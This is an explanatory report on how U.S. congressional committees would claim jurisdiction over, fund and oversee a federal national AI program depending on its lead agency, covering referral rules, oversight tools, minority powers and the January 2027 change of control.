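# Congressional committee jurisdiction and oversight of a national AI program

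## How does Congress divide and exercise oversight?

Congressional oversight is the United States Congress's review and supervision of the executive branch. Members do most of it through committees, each responsible for particular subjects. The committee in charge of a subject drafts the laws on it and questions the officials who carry them out. When the work is secret, the committee's members may also be among the few legislators told about it. If the federal government built or operated advanced AI itself, the choice of lead agency (the department or office that directs the program and answers for it) would largely determine which committees had these roles.

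The Constitution has no clause on oversight. The Supreme Court has inferred the power from Congress's power to legislate, most firmly in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), where it unanimously called inquiry, with the means to enforce it, an essential aid to lawmaking. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) traces the practice to 1792, when the House investigated General Arthur St. Clair's defeat by a coalition of American Indian tribes. President Washington gave the House the papers it wanted, but he also concluded that a president could withhold papers whose disclosure would injure the public. The two branches have argued about that exception ever since.

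### What a national AI program could be

A national AI program is one that the federal government leads and funds to build or operate advanced AI, within one agency or across several. It could be a largely open research effort, like the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, or a single classified project to train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), like the Manhattan Project.

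The second idea has had official support. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But as of early December 2026, no classified federal project to build frontier models is publicly known. That is only modest evidence that none exists, since a secret project would leave little public trace.

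The executive branch visibly steers the private companies that build such models. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So a milder form of the oversight problem already exists without any government-built model.

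### The kinds of committee

A standing committee is permanent and has a fixed list of subjects on which it can both write bills and conduct oversight. A chamber creates a select or special committee by resolution, usually for one subject and often for a limited time, and many of these committees cannot report bills to the floor. The Senate set one up in 1941 under Harry Truman to look for fraud and mismanagement in the war effort. When it ended in 1948, a permanent investigations subcommittee took over its functions. The House used a variant in April 2020, when it created a select subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis because many committees each had jurisdiction over part of the subject. A joint committee has members from both chambers.

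Most standing committees are authorizing committees, which write the laws that create programs and set their powers and limits. An authorization usually allows Congress to fund a program but does not guarantee funding. The money comes through annual spending bills, which the Appropriations Committee in each chamber writes in subcommittees that each cover certain agencies. Any sizeable program therefore answers to at least two committees in each chamber, and those committees may disagree about it.

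The House and Senate intelligence committees are formally "select" committees, but both are permanent and write legislation. The Senate created its committee by S. Res. 400 in May 1976. The House followed with H. Res. 658 in July 1977, and its committee's charter is now clause 11 of House Rule X, as Budget Counsel's *House Rule X* (2017), a reprint of the House's annotated rules, explains.

Each chamber has one committee with general authority to investigate. In the House it is Oversight and Government Reform, and in the Senate it is Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The House committee may investigate any matter at any time, but if the matter belongs to another standing committee, it must share its findings with that committee. Investigating a matter does not give it the right to legislate on it. House Oversight could therefore question a program's managers while another committee,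 perhaps one more supportive of the program, wrote the legislation governing it.

### Jurisdiction and referral

House Rule X and Senate Rule XXV are the main sources of committee jurisdiction. Both list subjects and generally do not name agencies, programs or laws, so several committees can oversee the same agency or different parts of the same activity, according to the Congressional Research Service. When committees disagree about which of them has jurisdiction over a subject, the parliamentarians, the nonpartisan officers who advise each chamber on its rules, make the definitive judgment.

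A committee also cannot compel anyone to answer questions outside its jurisdiction. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a House committee authorized to investigate "lobbying activities" demanded information from the secretary of an organization that sold political books. The Supreme Court read the phrase to cover only direct approaches to Congress and held that the committee had no power to enforce its demand. The resolution creating any future select committee on AI would likewise limit what the committee could compel an agency or company to disclose, and careless drafting would give a reluctant witness a defense.

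Committee jurisdictions can change. The House cut its committees from 44 to 19 in 1947 and has added and abolished others since. It readopts its rules at the start of each two-year Congress, usually with amendments, and last did so on January 3, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* covers the 2025 changes. A House majority could therefore reassign jurisdiction over AI on the first day of a new Congress. The Senate treats its rules as continuing from one Congress to the next, which makes sudden changes less likely there.

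Referral, the assignment of a new bill to committee, works differently in the two chambers. In the House, the Speaker refers bills, in practice on the parliamentarian's advice. Under Rule XII, the Speaker normally names one primary committee. The Speaker may also send the bill to other committees at the same time or in sequence, divide it among them, and set deadlines. However, when the House itself refers a bill, it may choose any committee regardless of the jurisdictional rules, according to the House manual.

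In the Senate, the presiding officer, on the parliamentarian's advice, sends the whole bill to the committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. Referring a bill to more than one committee requires unanimous consent or a joint motion by the two party leaders, and is uncommon. A bill that combined work at the national laboratories with export controls on chips might go to several House committees but only one Senate committee.

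These procedures govern bills. Nobody refers a hearing, and any committee with a plausible claim to the subject can hold one.

### The tools and who controls them

In a 1984 article, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided oversight into "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, members examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, as in the yearly budget hearings. Fire alarms are arrangements that let outsiders alert Congress to problems. In 2014, for example, journalists and an inspector general exposed long waits for care at veterans' hospitals, and Congress then investigated and legislated. Few outsiders could raise an alarm about a classified AI project, so members would depend much more on patrols by whichever committees had access.

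| Tool | Who controls it | What it does, and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | The committee chair, who sets the subject and picks most witnesses | Puts testimony on record, in public or closed session; most witnesses come voluntarily |
| Depositions | Chairs of nearly all House standing committees in 2025–26; some Senate committees | Sworn questioning in private, often by staff |
| Subpoenas | A committee majority, or the chair alone where the rules allow | Compels documents and testimony within the committee's jurisdiction |
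| Required reports | Congress by statute, usually in text that a committee drafted | Obliges an agency to disclose on a schedule or after a set event |
| Senate confirmation | The Senate, after a hearing in the relevant committee | Extracts commitments from nominees; no use for posts that need no confirmation |
| Spending limits | The Appropriations committees, then both chambers and the president | Fixes the purpose, amount and duration of funds, and can forbid particular uses |
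| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress, whose auditor it is; statutes and requests from committee leaders set its work | Audits programs; agencies can decline its recommendations |
| Inspectors general | Offices inside the agencies; the president can remove those he appoints | Audit and investigate, and report to both the agency head and Congress |

Much day-to-day oversight doesn't require formal powers. Committee staff call their contacts at an agency, ask for a briefing and usually get one. An authorizing or appropriations committee can also write instructions into the report that accompanies a bill. These instructions aren't legally binding, but an agency that ignores them may get less money or less freedom in the next bill.

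Committees can use subpoenas when cooperation fails, but their rules for issuing them vary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, noted in a May 2026 guide for congressional staff that the chair of Senate Homeland Security no longer needs the consent of the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, to issue one. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of Senate Commerce, was seeking the same power. Republicans changed the Homeland Security rule for their own chair, but a Democratic successor will have the same power if the committee keeps the rule.

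Enforcement is the weak point of congressional oversight of the executive branch. Congress can cite an official for criminal contempt, but the Justice Department, which works for the same president, decides whether to prosecute. A civil suit can outlast the Congress that brought it. Committees also have to follow their own rules, and the Supreme Court overturned contempt convictions in 1963 and 1966 because committees had broken them.

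Senators can question a nominee about safety at a confirmation hearing and later hold that person to the answers, but only if the job requires Senate consent. A law creating a national AI program could require Senate confirmation for its director. If an administration instead set up the program under existing authority, it could put someone in charge who never had a confirmation hearing.

### What a minority party can compel

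Individual members and the minority party have very little formal oversight power. An individual member, of either party, cannot issue a subpoena or convene an official hearing. Rapallo (2026), in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, catalogues the rights of minority members. They can invite some witnesses to hearings. They can also move in committee to subpoena a person or a document, but will lose unless members of the majority defect or stay away. In July 2025, for example, three Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee joined Democrats to demand the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. House members can also introduce a resolution of inquiry, which asks the administration for facts and puts pressure on a committee to act within a deadline, though the majority can vote it down.

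Minority members can also ask GAO for an investigation, and GAO accepts requests from ranking members as well as chairs. The closest they have to a power to compel information is a 1928 statute that lets any seven members of House Oversight, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information that an agency "shall" supply. Courts have not settled whether members can enforce it. A federal appeals court let a lawsuit to do so proceed in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

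A November 2026 dispute over the chipmaker Nvidia shows how the powers of committee chairs differ from those of minority members. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records that Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee about Nvidia and export controls. Lutnick had been on the witness list for a December 3 hearing but no longer was. Kim could object publicly but could not put him back on the list. Meanwhile, three Republican-chaired House committees, including a select committee on China, had scheduled an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for December 1.

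### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control on January 3, 2027. *'Lawyer up'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that on election night NBC estimated they would hold about 248 of the 435 House seats, while CNBC projected at least 235. They could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on November 19. The majority party supplies the chair of every standing committee, who sets the agenda, controls most of the staff and takes the lead on subpoenas.

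The history of the House Oversight Committee shows how much a chair's politics can matter. Dan Burton issued 1,052 subpoenas on his own authority between 1997 and 2002, many of them about alleged misconduct by President Clinton. Under Tom Davis, the committee sent the Bush administration three from 2003 to 2005. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers every recipient and the second only the administration. But Republicans ran the committee throughout, and the main change was in who held the White House.

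The incoming chairs will again face a president of the other party. Hendrix and Jackson note that Hakeem Jeffries, in line to be Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. President Trump has threatened to veto whatever a Democratic Congress passes, and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override him. They can still issue subpoenas without his signature and refuse to pass his spending bills. Until 2029, a Democratic Congress is therefore better placed to find out what the executive branch is doing with advanced AI, or to withhold money from it, than to enact a law for a national program over the president's objection.

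## Which committees would oversee the program under each lead agency?

Neither chamber's rules mention artificial intelligence. A committee that wanted to oversee a national AI program would have to claim jurisdiction under language written for other subjects, such as defense, energy research or interstate commerce. Which language applied would depend mostly on which agency ran the program and partly on what the program did.

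Both chambers define committee jurisdictions mostly by subject, but several of the House's entries name an agency. The *Rules of the House of Representatives* give one committee jurisdiction over the "general management" of the Energy Department and another jurisdiction over the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* name neither agency, though both chambers' rules name the Defense Department. For a civilian program, then, changing the lead agency would have more predictable effects in the House than in the Senate.

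The table shows where authority would most likely fall under the rules for 2025–26. The House may amend its list in January 2027.

| Lead agency | House authorizing committees | Senate authorizing committees | Appropriations subcommittee (same in both chambers) | Senate committee for the leader's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense | Armed Services; some posts need no confirmation |
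| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services | Defense | Armed Services and Intelligence, one after the other |
| Energy Department: Office of Science | Science, Space, and Technology; Energy and Commerce | Energy and Natural Resources; Commerce might contest general AI research | Energy and Water Development | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Energy Department: National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Armed Services; Energy and Commerce for departmental management | Armed Services | Energy and Water Development | Armed Services |
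| Commerce Department: National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Science, Space, and Technology; Energy and Commerce for effects on commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Commerce, Justice, Science | Commerce for NIST's director; none for the head of its AI center |
| White House: Office of Science and Technology Policy | Science, Space, and Technology; Oversight | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Commerce, Justice, Science | Commerce |
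| White House: an adviser or council | Oversight; others by subject | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs; others by subject | Usually Financial Services and General Government | Usually none |
| New department or independent agency | Oversight for the bill creating it; afterwards probably Science or Energy and Commerce | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs for the bill creating it; afterwards probably Commerce | None until the Appropriations committees assign one | Depends on the agency's subject |

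The two general investigating committees, House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security, could investigate the program whichever agency led it. A 1928 statute lets seven members of House Oversight demand information from agencies, but in 2023 and again in 2025, the House required the committee's chair to be one of the seven. The minority therefore can't use one of its few ways to demand information unless the chair joins.

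In the Senate, the committee that writes an agency's laws usually also considers the nominee to lead it. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Appointee Positions Requiring Senate Confirmation and Committees Handling Nominations* (2021) explains that Rule XXV, the list of committee jurisdictions used to refer bills, is also the main guide for referring nominations.

### The Defense Department

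A program in the Defense Department would have the simplest oversight. House Armed Services has jurisdiction over "the Department of Defense generally" and over "scientific research and development in support of the armed services". The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Committee Jurisdiction* lists equivalent jurisdiction in the Senate, including the department itself, "common defense" and "military research and development". Each committee could claim the program based on both the agency running it and its purpose. No other authorizing committee could claim it on both grounds unless the program also did intelligence work.

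Oversight would still be somewhat divided within the committees. According to the Future of Life Institute, a single House Armed Services subcommittee, on cyber, information technologies and innovation, covers the department's AI policy and programs. In the Senate, the Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee covers the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and the Cybersecurity subcommittee covers research and purchasing for cyber operations. A model that DARPA built and military hackers used would fall under both Senate subcommittees.

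The Armed Services committees could also revise a program's powers and limits each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress has passed annually for more than six decades. They have already used the NDAA to legislate on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the act for fiscal year 2025 requires "positive human actions" to deploy nuclear weapons.

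The Defense subcommittee of each Appropriations Committee would fund most of the work. If the department built a data center on a military base, some of the money might come through the subcommittee that handles military construction and veterans' affairs.

The Senate Armed Services Committee would hold confirmation hearings for the defense secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. DARPA's director does not need Senate confirmation, but the committee could still call the director to a hearing.

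### An intelligence agency

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is both an intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department, so two committees in each chamber can claim jurisdiction over it.

The House Intelligence Committee has jurisdiction over the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Director of National Intelligence and the National Intelligence Program. The program is the budget for intelligence that serves the government as a whole, and it pays for much of the NSA's work. The committee also covers the intelligence activities of all other departments, expressly including the Defense Department's "tactical intelligence and intelligence-related activities". The overlap with Armed Services is deliberate, because the House added the same words to that committee's entry in 1995 to clarify its role.

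House Intelligence has had one exclusive power since 2001, which is to review the "sources and methods" of the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Intelligence Program. If the NSA trained a model to analyze intercepted messages, House Intelligence could argue that the model was a method and that Armed Services had no right to study how it worked. Armed Services could reply that clause 11 of Rule X lets any committee review an intelligence activity that "directly affects" a matter in its own jurisdiction. Both arguments have support in the rules, and the outcome would probably depend on the committees' chairs and the House leadership.

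The Senate is more explicit about the NSA. The U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* reprints S. Res. 400, the charter of Senate Intelligence, as later amended. It gives the committee the NSA's intelligence activities and the authorization of the agency's funding. It also sets out how the committee must share:

- If Senate Intelligence reports a bill on the NSA that also touches Armed Services' jurisdiction, the chair of Armed Services can ask for it.
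- Armed Services then has 10 days to consider the bill, not counting days when the Senate is out of session. A party leader can obtain five more.
- If Armed Services does not report the bill in time, it automatically loses it.
- Senate Intelligence has the same right to bills from other committees that touch its own subjects.

These sharing rights do not cover bills solely about the CIA or the Director of National Intelligence. Senate Armed Services would therefore have a right to see legislation for an AI program at the NSA, but not for one at the CIA. In the House, where the exemption is broader, the Speaker must normally send an Intelligence bill to any standing committee whose subjects it touches, unless the relevant provisions concern only the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence or the National Intelligence Program. House Armed Services would therefore have no automatic right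 to review provisions that dealt only with the NSA's share of the National Intelligence Program.

The two chambers also reserve seats on their intelligence committees for members of other committees. The House committee must include at least one member each from Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Judiciary. The Senate gives two seats to each of the corresponding committees and makes the chair and ranking member of Armed Services non-voting members. Neither chamber reserves a seat for its science, energy or commerce committee. The people in Congress who know most about civilian AI research might therefore have no colleague on the committee overseeing an NSA program. Committee membership also affects who can learn the program's secrets.

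The Senate Intelligence Committee advanced the intelligence authorization act for 2025, which established an AI Security Center within the NSA, according to the Future of Life Institute. Most of the NSA's money comes through the Defense appropriations subcommittees, whichever authorizing committee takes the lead.

Two Senate committees review a nominee to run the NSA. Under the resolution in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Amending Senate Resolution 400* (2014), an active-duty officer's nomination goes first to Armed Services and then to Intelligence for up to 30 calendar days. A civilian's nomination goes to Intelligence first and then to Armed Services. The Senate followed that order in January 2017, when President Obama nominated Robert Storch, a civilian, as the agency's inspector general. More recently, the Congressional Record's *Committee on Intelligence (Senate, Select)*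 shows that the committee reported the nomination of Joshua Rudd to head both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, in February 2026. Both committees can ask such a nominee for commitments about AI, but the second cannot hold up the nomination indefinitely.

### The Energy Department's Office of Science

The Department of Energy's Office of Science funds civilian research and oversees many of the department's 17 national laboratories, along with some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Two House committees would have strong claims to oversee an AI program there.

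House Science has jurisdiction over "all energy research, development, and demonstration" and "all federally owned or operated nonmilitary energy laboratories", along with a general claim to scientific research. Energy and Commerce has jurisdiction over "general management of the Department of Energy" and "national energy policy generally". On a plain reading, House Science would write the law on what the laboratories research, and Energy and Commerce the law on how the department is run. A bill that created an under secretary for AI would probably go to Energy and Commerce. As a loose precedent, the Agriculture Committee had jurisdiction in 1976 over a bill that dealt only with executive-level posts in the Agriculture Department.

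The division has built up over several decades, largely through transfers from what is now Energy and Commerce to what is now House Science:

- In 1958 a new science committee took over the Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST.
- In 1975 it gained energy research other than nuclear research. It gained nuclear research in 1977, when the House divided up the subject of atomic energy.
- In 1981 a single reform gave the "general management" clause to Energy and Commerce and specifically put the nonmilitary laboratories under the science committee. The committees also published memoranda of understanding about their boundaries.
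- In 1995 House Science gained the commercial application of energy technology.

The line can be hard to apply to a safety requirement. If a bill required the laboratories to test a model for dangerous abilities before training a larger one, House Science could call this a rule about research, while Energy and Commerce could call it a rule about how the department manages its facilities. The Speaker would probably name House Science the primary committee because the bill regulated laboratory work, but might also send the bill to Energy and Commerce.

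The House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearings cover more than management. Its staff memo *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed officials from the Departments of Energy and Commerce as witnesses and briefed members on the Office of Science's computing research and NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The House Science Committee has the stronger claim to legislate on both subjects. The hearing is therefore good evidence that two House committees would question officials about an Energy Department program, but weaker evidence about which committee would write the program's law.

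Unlike the House, the Senate gives one committee, Energy and Natural Resources, both "energy policy" and "energy research and development". The Senate Commerce Committee has "science, engineering, and technology research and development and policy". The boundary is therefore between energy research and other research, and a general-purpose AI model is not obviously energy research. If a laboratory trained one, Senate Commerce could argue that the program was a technology project that happened to use the Energy Department's computers. The House Science Committee does not have this problem, because its jurisdiction explicitly includes the laboratories and also covers scientific research in general.

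So far, practice favors Senate Energy. The House Energy and Commerce Committee noted in its memo that the Senate committee held a hearing in 2023 on the Energy Department's role in AI, with the deputy energy secretary as a witness. The proposed Department of Energy AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its main actions, also came from the Senate committee. A dispute's outcome would matter more in the Senate than in the House, because the losing Senate committee would normally have no formal part in writing the bill.

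The Energy and Water Development subcommittees would fund the program. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee would handle nominations for energy secretary, under secretary for science and director of the Office of Science. Most laboratory directors work for the contractors that run the laboratories, and none need Senate confirmation.

### The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency

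The National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent part of the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have large supercomputers. If it led the program, the main authorizing committees would be the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which also oversee the Defense Department.

House Armed Services has jurisdiction over "military applications of nuclear energy". Senate Armed Services has jurisdiction over the broader "national security aspects of nuclear energy", which would more easily cover something like a model that helps inspectors detect nuclear smuggling. According to the Future of Life Institute, House Armed Services authorizes substantial parts of the Energy Department, mainly through the NDAA.

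Both phrases concern nuclear energy, and neither clearly covers a general-purpose model run at Los Alamos. The Armed Services committees would have to rely on their authority over the common defense. House Science has jurisdiction only over "nonmilitary" laboratories, but it could use its general authority over scientific research and its separate duty to review nonmilitary research across the government. Armed Services would almost certainly keep a program that designed weapons, but jurisdiction over one that used a weapons laboratory to study proteins could be disputed.

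Energy and Commerce would keep its claim to jurisdiction over the management of the Department of Energy, including the department's nuclear agency. It also has a duty to review programs "relating to nuclear and other energy". This gives it a reason to investigate security failures or bad contracts at a weapons laboratory, even when Armed Services writes the law governing the program.

The Energy and Water Development subcommittee in each chamber funds both the Office of Science and the nuclear agency, so the appropriators would be the same whichever of the two led the program. Because the Genesis Mission draws on both civilian and weapons laboratories, these subcommittees can compare spending across the whole effort more easily than any one authorizing committee can. The confirmation process would depend on the lead agency. Senate Armed Services examines a nominee to head the nuclear agency,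 although that person reports to an energy secretary whom Senate Energy examined.

### The Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's main AI office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests advanced models. The House Science Committee's jurisdiction explicitly includes NIST. The Senate Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over "standards and measurement" and broad authority over technology research. Both committees have advanced bills to establish such a testing office by law, according to the Future of Life Institute. The House version was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act.

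Energy and Commerce would have a weaker claim over a program led by the Commerce Department than over one led by the Energy Department. The Future of Life Institute describes the committee as having jurisdiction over both departments, but the House rule mentions the management of only the Energy Department. For the Commerce Department, the committee must rely on its jurisdiction over "interstate and foreign commerce generally". That would be enough for a bill requiring companies to submit their models for testing, but it would be a weaker basis for a bill about how NIST ran its own experiments.

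Oversight therefore also depends on which office within the department runs the program. If the commerce secretary ran a large AI program directly instead of through NIST, House Science could no longer rely on its explicit jurisdiction over NIST. It would have to argue that the program was scientific research, while Energy and Commerce would argue that it was industrial policy. Senate Commerce would have a good claim either way.

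The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad. Congressional rules treat export controls as a separate subject, under House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. That is why Senator Kim wanted Secretary Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate Banking rather than Senate Commerce. House Foreign Affairs has also advanced the ENFORCE Act, which would let the president require export licenses for dangerous AI systems. If the Commerce Department both built models and controlled the export of chips or models, four committees would have clear claims to oversee parts of its work, and House Energy and Commerce might also have one.

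The Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittees fund both NIST and the export control bureau. Senate Commerce reviews the nominee for NIST director, who is also an under secretary of commerce. The head of CAISI does not need Senate confirmation, so senators who wanted commitments about model testing would have to get them from that person's superiors.

### A White House office

A program run from the White House may or may not have a Senate-confirmed leader, depending on the office. The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, needs Senate confirmation. Senate Commerce handles the nomination and oversees the office along with House Science, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Commerce, Justice, Science appropriations subcommittees fund the office.

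A president could instead put a personal adviser in charge or use the staff of the National Security Council. The national security adviser doesn't need Senate confirmation, and neither did David Sacks when President Trump made him White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. No authorizing committee's jurisdiction lists such an office by name. The Financial Services and General Government subcommittees of the Appropriations Committees fund most White House staff, so they would be among the few panels with direct power over the office.

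Getting the leader to testify could also be difficult. Administrations of both parties have argued that Congress cannot compel a president's close advisers to appear. Federal trial judges rejected the argument in 2008 and 2019, in cases about the former White House counsels Harriet Miers and Don McGahn. Even so, committees waited about two years after the subpoena to question each of them. After a delay that long, testimony about the safety of a model already in use might no longer be useful.

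House Oversight has the strongest general claim. In 2019, the House amended its rules to make clear that the committee's duty to review government activities includes "the Executive Office of the President". The Senate Homeland Security committee's jurisdiction, inherited from Governmental Affairs, is less direct. It refers to the efficiency of "all agencies and departments of the Government", and a White House lawyer could argue that a handful of presidential advisers is neither an agency nor a department.

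Congress would still have some oversight. A small White House staff could direct a program but could not easily build data centers or train models, so it would need an agency or contractors for that work. If the Energy Department's laboratories trained the models, the House Science Committee could question the department's officials. The officials could describe the work but might not know, or might refuse to discuss, why the White House had ordered it.

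### A new department or independent agency

Congress could also create a new agency, such as the Department of Artificial Intelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The committees that handle the bill creating the agency might not oversee it afterwards.

The House Oversight committee has jurisdiction over "reorganizations in the executive branch of the Government". The Senate gives "organization and reorganization of the executive branch" to the Governmental Affairs committee, now Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Both would have good claims to a bill creating a new agency. Other committees would claim the bill's substantive parts, especially if it transferred agencies they oversee. Congress could also name committees in the statute to receive the new agency's reports, which would give them information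 without changing their jurisdiction.

Once the agency existed, most later referrals would depend on its subject. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) is one model for an independent research agency. House Science's jurisdiction includes NASA by name, and Senate Commerce's includes "nonmilitary aeronautical and space sciences". An AI research agency would probably go to the same two committees. If the new agency mainly regulated private companies, Energy and Commerce would have a better claim in the House because of its authority over commerce. In the Senate, Commerce would be the most likely choice in both cases. If the agency did both research and regulation, jurisdiction would again be divided between committees in the House but stay with one committee in the Senate.

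If Congress moved the NSA's AI work into a new department, the House and Senate intelligence committees would keep their claim to jurisdiction over that work. Both committees have jurisdiction over any reorganization to the extent that it involves intelligence activities, and over the authorization of funds for successors to the agencies they oversee. The House wording also covers a successor "program".

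Each chamber could instead create a committee for the new department, but this can take time. The House used a temporary select committee in 2002 to handle the bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security. It did not create a permanent committee for that department until January 2005, more than two years after the bill passed. Until a chamber created a new committee, its existing committees would oversee the new department.

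A program spread across several agencies would involve several committees. In 1989, a bill to coordinate federal research on groundwater contamination, a much less contentious subject than AI, went to the House Science Committee and four others. A bill to coordinate AI work at the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments could easily involve as many.

### Moving a program from Energy to Defense

If an administration transferred an AI program from the Office of Science to the Defense Department, along with its staff, budget and computers, House Science would lose its claim to the laboratory work and nonmilitary research. Energy and Commerce would lose its claim based on jurisdiction over the Energy Department's management. In the Senate, Energy and Natural Resources would lose both the program and its role in confirming the official responsible for it. The Armed Services committees would take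 over, replacing two main authorizing committees in the House and one in the Senate. In appropriations, the Defense subcommittees would replace the Energy and Water Development subcommittees.

A transfer from the nuclear weapons agency would change less, because the Armed Services committees would already oversee the program and Senate Armed Services would already handle the leader's confirmation. The Energy and Commerce Committee and the Energy and Water Development subcommittees would lose the most authority.

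The location of the computers could affect committee jurisdiction as much as the choice of lead agency. If the Defense Department directed the program but the models still ran at a civilian laboratory such as Oak Ridge, House Science would keep its claim to the laboratory. There is also a precedent for House Science keeping a role when research takes place on military property. In 1978 it shared jurisdiction with Armed Services and the Interior committee over bills to test oil shale technology, some of it on naval reserves.

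Some committees would keep a claim even if everything moved to the Defense Department, because the program would still need electricity, buildings, equipment and perhaps customers:

- **Power.** Energy and Commerce has the reliability of the grid, electricity rates and the siting of generating plants. Senate Energy has "energy regulation and conservation". If a civilian reactor supplied the power, the Senate's Environment and Public Works Committee would also have a claim, through its authority over nonmilitary environmental regulation of nuclear energy.
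- **Data centers.** House Transportation and Infrastructure and Senate Environment and Public Works have federal buildings and grounds in general. House Natural Resources and Senate Energy have public lands. On a military base, House Armed Services would have the stronger claim, because it has military "reservations and establishments".
- **Equipment.** House Financial Services and Senate Banking have "defense production". They would have a claim if the government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of a company's other customers, to obtain chips. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking would keep export controls.
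- **Commerce.** If the department licensed its models to private companies, Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce could claim the effects on consumers and competition.

The House has divided jurisdiction over a military energy project in this way before. In 1986, the Armed Services and Interior committees shared jurisdiction over a resolution on the Hanford reactor in Washington State. The reactor supplied power to the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier. Armed Services was responsible for military nuclear energy, and Interior had a claim because of the sale of electricity.

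Such a claim would not give a committee the same authority as the committees that authorize the program. Energy and Commerce could investigate how much electricity a military data center used and whether that raised local bills. If the committee demanded the results of the model's safety tests, the department could object, as the witness did in *Rumely*, that the question fell outside the committee's authority. The committee would have a better case if the tests concerned a danger to the grid, such as a model's ability to attack power stations.

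## How do committees gain and defend control of a new subject?

Either chamber could add AI to its written list of committee subjects, but committees rarely wait for that and usually acquire a new subject one bill at a time. The political scientist David King gave the standard account of this process in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (1994) and extended it in the book *Turf Wars* (1997).

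Members want jurisdiction because, as one staff director told King, it determines "whether you'll have a seat at the table when important decisions are being made". It also brings publicity. In the 1980s James Florio chaired a House subcommittee with authority over the Federal Trade Commission. He used that authority to take up antitrust and then trade, and was pleased when a headline linked his name to trade. Some committees employ staff known as "border cops" to guard their subjects and look for new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a House chairman: "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs."

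### How a referral becomes a precedent

King distinguishes the jurisdiction listed in the rules from "common law" jurisdiction, which committees build up through past referrals, as judges build law from earlier cases. When a member introduces a bill on a subject that no committee clearly holds, the parliamentarians must refer it to one, normally within a day. They ask where the "weight of the bill" lies and pick the committee whose existing subjects are closest, partly so that members with some relevant expertise will handle it. Later bills on the subject follow the first, and a former staff director told King that a committee that loses with the parliamentarians has lost forever.

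Under these precedents, the parliamentarians also presume that amendments to a law belong to the committee that originated the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*. The committee that wrote the founding statute of a national AI program would therefore have a strong claim to any later bill that tightened the program's safety requirements.

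The House committee now called Energy and Commerce gained health policy through a series of such referrals. In the 1790s it handled trade and shipping, which led to bills on navigation safety and then on quarantine at seaports. In 1798 Congress passed the committee's bill creating the Marine Hospital Service. Boiler explosions on steamboats killed 1,155 people on the western rivers between 1848 and 1852, and the service put hospitals along the busiest rivers. When yellow fever and cholera spread later in the century, the service was the only federal health organization able to help. By 1900 the committee had a broad claim to health bills, but the House didn't write that claim into its rules until 1946.

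King tested the theory on the same committee's published hearings from 1947 to 1990. For hearings on bills, he measured the share of printed pages that concerned subjects the rules gave the committee. That share fell from more than 90 percent just after the 1946 reform to less than two-thirds by 1974. Over the whole period, the committee received bills on 133 new subjects, about three a year, and 110 of those subjects came up alongside one it already held.

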